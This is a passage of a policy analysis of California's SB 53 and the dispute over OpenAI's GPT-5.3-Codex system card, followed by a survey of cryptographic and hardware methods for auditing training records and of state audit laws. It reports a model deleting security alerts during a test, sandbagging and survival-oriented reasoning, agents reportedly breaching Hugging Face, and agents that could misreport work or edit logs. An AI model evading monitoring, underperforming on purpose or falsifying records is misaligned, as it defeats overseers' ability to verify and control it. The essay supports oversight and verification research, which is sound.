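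SB 53 does not create inspectors to look for breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against copying the law nationally, but its description fits the first public dispute, which began when a watchdog read a system card.

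### The rule and its interpretation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately, but that OpenAI delayed full access for automated use and restricted the riskiest cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released the same day, announced that this was the first model OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

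OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High cybersecurity rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which covered professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios in the network test, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

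That rating triggers safeguards listed in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Some protect against criminals who misuse the model. Others protect against a misaligned model, for example one that sabotages research. The dispute concerned when OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards for its own internal use of the model:

| Safety framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|
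| For a model rated High in cybersecurity: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment" | Such safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and would make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

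*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the framework. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the description of the risk, in the column next to the list of safeguards. OpenAI feared that a model with long-range autonomy and strong hacking skills could get around the company's monitoring. If the misalignment safeguards exist to address that risk, OpenAI could reasonably have meant them to apply only to models that pose it.

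But the list of safeguards does not include the condition. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, the line in the cybersecurity list adds little to that proposal.

Under the framework, one way OpenAI can show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough is to show, through evaluations of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot act autonomously in the dangerous way. This suggests that OpenAI had to demonstrate a lack of autonomy to satisfy the requirement. Under the system card's interpretation, however, the requirement applies only if the model is capable of such autonomy.

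*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's LessWrong post about the April 2025 version, was written before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, without mentioning autonomy. This is evidence for the Midas Project's interpretation, but the post includes the qualifier "probably", which suggests that the framework's text was not perfectly clear.

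### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", which measure related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed this. One proxy was TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it.

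Some outside results support OpenAI. The security company Irregular tested the model on scenarios that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyberattack, and the model solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up despite its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. Long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, which is harder than working alone on code.

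Other results, however, suggest that the model could work autonomously on long tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the model set off security alarms, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and finished the task. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model failed that scenario afterwards. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

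Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately performed badly on questions about its knowledge, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use. If a model does this in a test of autonomy, a low score does not show that it lacks the ability. Apollo did not show that this had happened in OpenAI's proxy tests.

The internal experts included OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can make decisions without it. The group's judgment may have been sound, but to check it, an outsider would need to see what evidence the group considered and when it reached its conclusion.

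OpenAI also used opposite defaults for the two abilities. It treated the model as dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability, and acted as if the model lacked it. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity default to autonomy, it would have found the safeguards hard to avoid, even on its own interpretation, because it had admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy.

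There is a practical case for treating safeguards against misuse and misalignment differently. OpenAI considered misuse by outsiders the more immediate danger and had built defences against it. It had less experience with misalignment safeguards for internal use, and requiring them whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model can act autonomously could delay many harmless models.

### Who would win in court?

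The Attorney General would first have to show that SB 53 makes the *Preparedness Framework* binding. Nolan described it as binding in February but called it a voluntary commitment in July. OpenAI's public defence concerned the document's wording rather than whether it was binding.

A court would then have to decide what the framework requires. That is mainly a question of interpretation, whereas the burden of proof applies to facts. If the court adopted the Midas Project's interpretation, the Attorney General would not have to prove that the model was autonomous. The remaining questions would be whether OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale and whether its safeguards met the required standard.

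OpenAI's system card would help the Attorney General argue that the company did not meet the standard. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex, but its system reviewed the model's actions only afterward. The company acknowledged that this would not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require. It could still argue that other measures were sufficient, or that its evidence on autonomy satisfied the requirement.

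If the court adopted OpenAI's interpretation, the result could depend on the burden of persuasion:

| What a party must prove about autonomy | Likely result on the published evidence |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General must prove that the model more likely than not had it | OpenAI wins |
| OpenAI must prove that the model more likely than not lacked it | Uncertain, with some advantage to OpenAI |
| OpenAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the model lacked it | OpenAI loses |

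These are estimates, and internal records could change them. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 65% chance that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI would win under the ordinary civil standard regardless of which side had the burden of proof, but it would lose if it had to meet a higher standard, such as 75%. If the judge decides that the proxy tests are too weak to support any estimate, the side with the burden loses.

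A different law could borrow SB 53's rule for whistleblower cases. The Attorney General would first have to prove that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and used it widely inside the company. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an exception applied. This would give OpenAI a reason to develop a good test of autonomy before it needed one, whereas under SB 53 the lack of a test makes the Attorney General's case harder.

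### An interpretation published on release day

OpenAI did not backdate anything, and the system card openly discusses the problem. The April 2025 framework is public, so anyone can compare it with the system card. A company that wanted to hide a breach could have quietly edited the framework or said nothing.

A developer that interprets its framework after a model reaches a threshold can choose the interpretation that allows the release, just as someone who writes a test plan after seeing the results can choose criteria that the results meet. Checking the dates on the documents would not reveal that the developer had chosen its interpretation this way.

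OpenAI may have intended the rule to mean what it later said it meant. Gaps in a rule often appear only when someone first applies it, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach this threshold. Drafts or minutes from April 2025 that mention autonomy as a condition would be good evidence, provided OpenAI could prove when they were written. An employee's recollection in February 2026 would be weaker evidence.

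Even honest staff may lean towards concluding that a model falls below a capability threshold when that is the convenient answer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that its old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Any framework that requires expensive safeguards once a model reaches a threshold could create the same pressure.

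Clearer wording would help only in part, because developers can still dispute which models a clear limit covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

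SB 53 has a procedure for changing a framework but none for interpreting one. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and the reasons for the change. A developer could therefore weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. It would have to publish a transparency report by Tuesday, but the report only has to summarise the steps the developer took.

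Legislators could require developers to publish any changes to their safety procedures, and any interpretations of them, before testing the model they apply to. An urgent correction could still take effect immediately if it made a rule stricter. Courts could interpret unclear rules against the developer that wrote them, as they sometimes do with contracts. Developers would then have a reason to find ambiguities early, but also a reason to promise less.

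### The law after the dispute

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The public therefore could not tell whether the office was acting on the complaint. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from AI companies' employees, but the summary must combine the reports and keep them anonymous, so it may not show whether the office acted on a particular complaint.

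The argument about autonomy resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that a model that did this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, so the incident weakens any similar defence for the newer models but does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

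The incident also started a second dispute about wording. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at that level. But he noted that one way to reach it requires a model to find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not have been serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level but promised a technical report. OpenAI said that in August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and tested its research environments.

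SB 53's rules on incidents may not cover an attack like this one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets these conditions.

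Gallagher concludes that the laws lack minimum standards for frameworks, independent checks on compliance and any barrier to weakening a commitment that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's case illustrates the lack of minimum standards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law and left its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. In February 2026 it dropped the voluntary policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety requirements. Gallagher thinks the legal framework was easy to follow, so an auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed it.

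This is a drawback of making promises binding while letting companies choose what to promise. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an expert body under a regulator's supervision writes the standards that auditors apply. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. An expert body could update standards faster than a legislature, though it would still need access to what developers know.

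The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a more favourable assessment in November. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a "critical first step". They argue that governments could entrench bad rules if they act early, but could leave people exposed to serious harm if they act late. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

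On this view, the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is partly a success. OpenAI published its rule, its interpretation of that rule and the weaknesses in its evidence, which gave outsiders something specific to challenge. But OpenAI published system cards before SB 53, so the dispute does not show that the law caused the disclosure.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They say SB 53 gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The act lets officials receive reports and the Attorney General sue, but it does not require anyone to compare a system card with the logs. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a role in the outcome, including Anthropic and the California emergency office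 that receives incident reports.

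## Making records hard to invent or backdate

A developer that publishes a false system card can edit its logs to match, so anyone who compares the two needs to know that the logs are the originals. Cryptographic tools let a developer prove that it has not changed a record since a given date, even if it showed the record to no one at the time.

Suppose a developer is about to start a reinforcement learning run and wants to be able to prove afterwards that no grader saw the model's chain of thought. The run will have ten million episodes, which the developer divides into 1,000 segments of 10,000. For each episode, the developer's software stores the task, the model's full output, the exact text that reached the grader, and the score. At the end of each segment, it also saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights.

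### Committing to a file with a hash

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

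When a segment ends, the developer hashes the file of episode records and sends the hash to a regulator. Two years later, the developer hands over the file, and the regulator hashes it again. If anyone has since deleted a sentence of reasoning from the text that one grader received, the two hashes will not match.

The hash of a long file reveals nothing useful about its contents, but short records are easy to guess. If a record contained only the words "grader saw reasoning: no", an outsider could hash that phrase and see whether the result matched the record's hash. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing training, avoids this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. The developer reveals the salt along with the record.

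The regulator also has to require exactly one hash per segment. Otherwise the developer could send hashes of both a true file and a flattering one, and later produce whichever file suited it.

### Getting the date from someone else

A hash carries no date. If the developer keeps its hashes to itself, it can rewrite a file and compute a new hash at any time, so somebody else has to witness when the hash existed. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard way to do this, which engineers usually call RFC 3161. It works as follows:

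1. The developer sends the hash of a segment's records to a time-stamping authority, an outside organisation that provides this service.
2. The authority adds the time and signs the hash and the time together, using a secret key that only it holds.
3. The developer stores the signed reply with its records.
4. An auditor later recomputes the hash from the records, checks that it matches the one in the reply, and verifies the authority's signature.

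The timestamping authority never sees the records. Its signature proves only that they existed by the stated time, and the developer may have written them earlier or made them up. For example, a false account of a January test can have a genuine March timestamp.

The sooner a record is timestamped, the less time the developer has to fake it. If the developer gets a timestamp within an hour of finishing each segment, it has an hour to invent 10,000 plausible episodes. If it waits until the end of a three-month run, it has had months to rewrite the earliest segments. Ranbaxy could not have run a year's stability tests in one week and spread out the dates afterwards if a rule had required an outside timestamp on each result.

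A timestamping authority could sign a false date if someone bribed it or stole its key. A developer can reduce this risk by getting timestamps from two unrelated authorities.

### A log that only grows

If a file of 10,000 episodes has only one hash, an auditor needs the whole file to check a single episode. A hash tree avoids this. With eight records, for example, the developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair to get four hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, called the root.

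To prove that the fifth record belongs to the tree, the developer reveals that record and three hashes: the one for the sixth record, the one for the seventh and eighth together, and the one for the first four. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of ten million episodes needs only 24. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a 3 KB proof.

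Certificate Transparency, a system that protects web browsing, uses such trees on a large scale. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If an authority issues a site's certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as that site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the site's owner can notice one that it never requested.

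An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in one of these logs, as with the fifth record above. A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order. If the AI developer publishes a new root after every segment, an auditor who saved the March root can check in November that nobody has removed, inserted or altered an episode from before March.

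A log's operator could still show one version to a regulator and another to the public. To detect this, they have to compare the roots they received. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording decisions by AI systems, leaves that comparison to other tools. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) instead proposes publishing the root of the training logs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, while keeping the logs private.

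### Registering the test plan

A developer can record a test honestly and on time but still have chosen it because the model would pass. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the plan before anyone sees the results. To check the claim that graders did not see the model's reasoning, the developer and an auditor could agree before the run that a program will search all ten million records for reasoning in the text the graders received. They could also plan to alter the chain of thought in 30,000 randomly chosen episodes and see whether any score changes. The plan would state what counts as exposure and what the developer must do if the auditor finds any.

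The developer can publish the plan, or hash and timestamp it if publishing it would reveal the test questions. It should enter every plan in an append-only log, because it could otherwise register five plans privately and show only the one whose tests its model passed.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports an unusually strict safeguard against p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting the one with the desired result. The researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered their complete method on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. They later applied the method to six models released after that date. They could not have adjusted it to suit those models, because they had no access to them when they registered it.

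An AI developer can get part of this advantage by registering its plan before training ends, when the final version of the model does not yet exist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for an even earlier commitment, a public or otherwise verifiable plan made before anyone builds the evaluation.

The plan also has to cover how the developer will interpret the results. OpenAI published its interpretation of its own rule on misalignment safeguards on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

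Reviewers also need to know how many versions of a test the researchers tried, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends. If each of 20 versions has an independent 5% chance of giving a false pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

*Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists said that preregistration could lengthen projects and add stress, though they recommended it overall. According to the same paper, publishers and conferences in AI research did not require preregistration in October 2025.

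### Auditing the grader claim

With these tools, the developer makes commitments at three points and reveals the files behind them later:

| Time | What the developer commits to | What it reveals later | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The test plan and the grader code | Both files | Recomputes the hashes and checks the timestamps |
| After each segment | The root of the episode records and the hash of the checkpoint | The records and checkpoints the auditor asks for | Recomputes the root, scores episodes again and repeats the training |
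| After the run | The number of segments and the hash of the final model | The final model, or access to it | Checks that this is the model on sale |

A program can search every record for reasoning in the graders' input using little compute. This would reveal an honest mistake like Anthropic's if the records show what the graders received, but not whether somebody had removed the reasoning from the records before committing to them.

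An auditor can check whether a record leaves out text that the grader saw by running the grader again on the recorded text. Suppose the grader read a plan to cheat and gave a low score, but the record contains only the model's polite answer. The grader may now give a high score, and the mismatch would show that the record is false. If the score stays the same, the auditor cannot tell whether text is missing, but seeing any missing text did not affect training in that episode either, because a grader influences the model only through its scores.

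Detecting a rare effect requires rescoring many episodes. Suppose graders saw the reasoning in 8% of episodes and it changed the score in one in 1,000 of those. Rescoring one full segment of 10,000 episodes would have a 55% chance of including a changed score. Rescoring five segments, only 0.5% of the run, would have a 98% chance. But AI graders can give different scores to the same text, so the developer would have to make their scoring exactly repeatable.

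The auditor also has to check that the recorded scores produced the next checkpoint, by loading the previous checkpoint and repeating the training between the two. This takes a lot of compute, so auditors check a random sample of the segments between checkpoints.

### How many segments to check

Let *s* be the share of segments with false records. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − *s*, so *n* independent choices all miss the false ones with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, if the auditor's check always recognises a false segment:

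| Share of segments that are false | 10 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A dishonest developer does best to falsify as few segments as possible. If only one of the 1,000 is false, an auditor has to check 200 to have a 20% chance of finding it. That was the chance of detection at which honesty became cheaper than forgery in the section on courts. However, a developer with exposure in 8% of episodes throughout the run would have to falsify nearly every segment, so even a small sample would include false records.

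The developer must commit to its records before it learns which segments the auditor will check. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, follows this order. The full *ReplayAudit* design, by Xia and colleagues, selects the sample using a public random number that appears only after the developer has sealed its records, so neither side can influence the selection.

### Proving how a model was trained

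*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined the problem of proving which data produced a model. In its method, the developer gives an auditor the training data, code and checkpoints. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor mostly looks for evidence that takes less compute to check.

Language models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. If a developer claims to have used certain articles between checkpoints 7 and 8, the model's predictions of those articles should improve noticeably at checkpoint 8. The auditor can test this with about 1% of the data. The method also derives the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data changes the whole order, which makes it hard to invent a second dataset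 that appears to lead to the same model.

In experiments on models with up to a billion weights, these tests detected transcripts that joined two runs, and segments in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data. They could miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new training data as it goes, so it could not prove the grader claim.

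Repeating part of a training run exactly is also hard, because computers round their results. For example, a computer that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds the result to 100, it gets 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest auditor can end up with slightly different weights from an honest developer. An auditor who accepts these differences may also accept small dishonest changes.

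Xia and colleagues avoid this by making the calculations exactly repeatable on matching hardware. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three faults: two false measurements and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps found one of the false measurements, an update size recorded as zero that the auditor calculated as about 0.085. The audit stopped there, and separate checks aimed at the other two faults found both. In another experiment, all 29 audits of an honest run passed.

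They also tried checking steps with unusual measurements more often. This cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two experiments where the developer had changed how fast the model learned. It lengthened audits by a median of 38% where the developer had skipped updates, because those steps did not look unusual. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real auditor would not have.

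The company Gensyn went further and trained a model that anyone can audit. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fixed the order of every calculation so that different kinds of chips produce identical results. It published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A person with an ordinary computer can repeat one step and compare the hash, and many people together could check the whole run. Training took 29.5 days on 48 specialised chips and cost about five times as much as ordinary training methods. The model performs worse on standard tests than a comparable one trained on about ten times as much text.

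*Verde* (2025) describes a cheaper way to check the work when customers pay others to train a model. At least two companies run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee repeats only the disputed part. This at least doubles the total cost and fails if the companies agree to report the same false result.

All this research concerns ordinary training on a known dataset. To prove the grader claim, a developer would have to extend the research to reinforcement learning, where auditors must also be able to repeat the grading.

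### Secure hardware

Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which keeps programs and data encrypted and isolated even from the machine's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which the chip signs a hash of the program loaded in the enclave, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then verify that the enclave is running the agreed program.

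*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to run safety evaluations for parties that do not trust each other. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave and the auditor loads its encrypted test. Neither can see the other's files. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A public log stores the statement.

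Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested, provided it also runs in an enclave. This prevents a developer from testing one model and selling another, as Vitarine did with drugs.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, in Amazon's enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the difference to perhaps five times.

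*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves to audit fine-tuning. A large model does not fit in one enclave, so the provider trains it on ordinary chips and gives the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer then chooses a block covering a few layers and a few training steps, and an enclave reruns only that block. The customer learns whether the results match, allowing for small rounding differences, without seeing the weights.

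The table compares the largest models in these experiments and the main costs:

| Research | What it checks | Largest model (parameters) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Training data | 1 billion | About 1.3% of the original computing, plus any repeated training |
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning steps | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for repeated training alone | Training takes 13–50% longer with 7 billion |
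| Jin and colleagues | Fine-tuning with secret weights | 14 billion | Training takes 11–28% longer at that size |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Every step of the main training run | 1.6 billion | About five times ordinary training |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Evaluation results | 8 billion | About 48 times a graphics chip |

Some openly released models have about a trillion parameters, far more than the models in these experiments. Users of enclaves also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in enclaves.

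### Keeping trade secrets

Hashes and timestamps reveal no trade secrets, and a hash tree lets the developer disclose a few records while keeping the rest private. The disclosed records can still be sensitive. In Choi and colleagues' method, the auditor sees the data, code and weights and must keep them secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust.

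Developers could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights before the auditor chooses test questions, so the developer cannot train the model on those questions first. The developer then proves what score the model gets without revealing the weights.

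Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover only the main calculations in the model. The proof is about how the finished model performs, so it could not show what a grader saw.

Proving the training itself is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this kind of work as beginning to produce prototypes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs can hide the data and the weights but not the training method, which is often a trade secret too.

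### False first entries

Xia and colleagues note that sealing a record prevents later edits but does not make the record true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger in which an auditor checks the dataset's hash, the chain of entries, the first and last versions of the model, and whether the reported results match the entries. All four checks can succeed even if the developer did not train the model correctly.

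A log can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the software. Suppose one program logs the text intended for a grader, and another then adds the chain of thought to that text by mistake. The log will be complete and recorded on time, but it won't match what the grader received. Engineers should therefore record the text at the point where the grader receives it.

Another remedy is to take record-keeping away from the developer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that takes engineers' data and settings, trains the model itself, and signs a record of what it did. The prototype handles only simple tasks with tables and images, and users have to trust whoever runs the platform. A developer could also run its graders in an enclave that signs a hash of everything the graders receive, but this would be expensive for large graders.

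Repeated training has a related weakness, because code written to deceive an auditor can give the same result twice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could submit code that only appears to train the model. An auditor therefore has to read the code as well as run it. For the claim about the grader, this includes checking that no other program passes the reasoning to a grader.

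These methods do not show that the procedure was adequate. A developer could preregister an easy test, run it in an enclave and publish a flawless record.

### Runs that nobody logged

An auditor who samples a log cannot find a run that the developer left out. Omitted training is easier to detect if it contributed to the released model. If the log starts with the model's initial weights and ends with the hash of the released version, any unlogged training in between must leave a break or a false segment, which the auditor has some chance of finding.

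Other models are harder to cover, because an earlier model whose graders read the chain of thought may have written training examples for the released one. *Atlas* (2025) proposes linking the logs of successive stages of development so that an auditor can trace a model back to its sources, but this helps only if the developer declares them.

Some researchers want the chips themselves to keep records. If a regulator knew how much computing every chip had done, it could compare the total with the runs the developer declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed secure processor that could use such records to prove that certain operations did not take place, but says that making it resistant to attack still requires research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that within one to five years, individual chips could save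 occasional snapshots of a model's weights.

Even a full account of the computing a developer used might not settle the claim about the grader, because letting a grader read some extra text adds little to the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that detailed hardware records might show which training methods a developer used, but says that doing this without exposing the developer's secrets is an open problem.

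### Records of what AI agents do

AI agents now do some of the work that these records describe, such as running tests and changing training code. An agent's summary of its own work is weak evidence, because it may omit a failed test or describe one that never ran. An agent with access to the logs could also change them, much as GPT-5.3-Codex deleted security alerts during a test.

The software around the agent should write the record, and the agent should be unable to edit it. *Right to History* proposes recording agents' actions at the operating-system level, in a hash tree like those of Certificate Transparency. *NovaFabric* (2026) packages the record of a whole agent session, signs it, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for it, and adds it to a hash-tree log.

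In the running example, an agent might change the grader code halfway through the run. A sealed session record would show the command it gave and when, and an auditor could compare the new code with the version the developer had committed to. The record would not show why the agent made the change, and it would omit anything the agent did through a system the software did not monitor.

### What developers and laws use now

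Web browsers and software companies already rely on these tools. Besides Certificate Transparency, *AIREP* mentions Sigstore, which combines digital signatures with public logs so that users can check where software came from. It also mentions RFC 9943, a standard for registering signed statements and issuing receipts for them. Among AI developers, Gensyn has published step-by-step hashes for its small model, and OpenAI recommends tamper-proof transcripts of agents' work.

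Some laws already use parts of this approach. American drug regulation requires audit trails, and the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 creates a presumption that the date on a timestamp from an approved provider is accurate. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires an outside timestamp.

Lawmakers could require outside timestamps long before anyone can audit a frontier training run by repeating it. Xia and colleagues found that hashing and sealing the records added less than 1% to training time in their experiments. Nearly all the overhead came from making the calculations exactly repeatable. A developer that timestamps its test plans and the roots of its training logs today would give future auditors something to check.

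## Outside reviewers, and who must prove what to stop a release

Sealed records are useful only if somebody outside the company can open them and report what they contain. American states have begun to pass laws on auditing AI developers, and the largest developers have promised to give outside evaluators access. Lawmakers are also arguing about what should happen when a reviewer finds a problem and about who would have to convince whom before anyone could stop a release.

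### Audits under state law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, describes New York and California as already requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. It presents regular independent evaluation as an addition to these requirements. Under the state rules, the public therefore gets the developer's account of its own work, which no outside reviewer has to confirm.

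Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. If a developer releases models at regular intervals, they will have been in use for about six months on average when the next audit begins. The auditor can discover that staff skipped a procedure, but customers will already have the model. The auditor also has to rely on records that staff made months earlier.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to check whether a developer's internal controls meet state law. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone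 to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for what is being audited.

Each report must state whether the developer followed its internal safety standards, include the supporting documentation, describe the audit's limitations and end with a signed and dated statement on compliance. The auditor must keep all this for ten years. If a developer refused to show its training logs, a reader should be able to learn that from the description of the audit's limitations. A system card doesn't have to disclose such a refusal.

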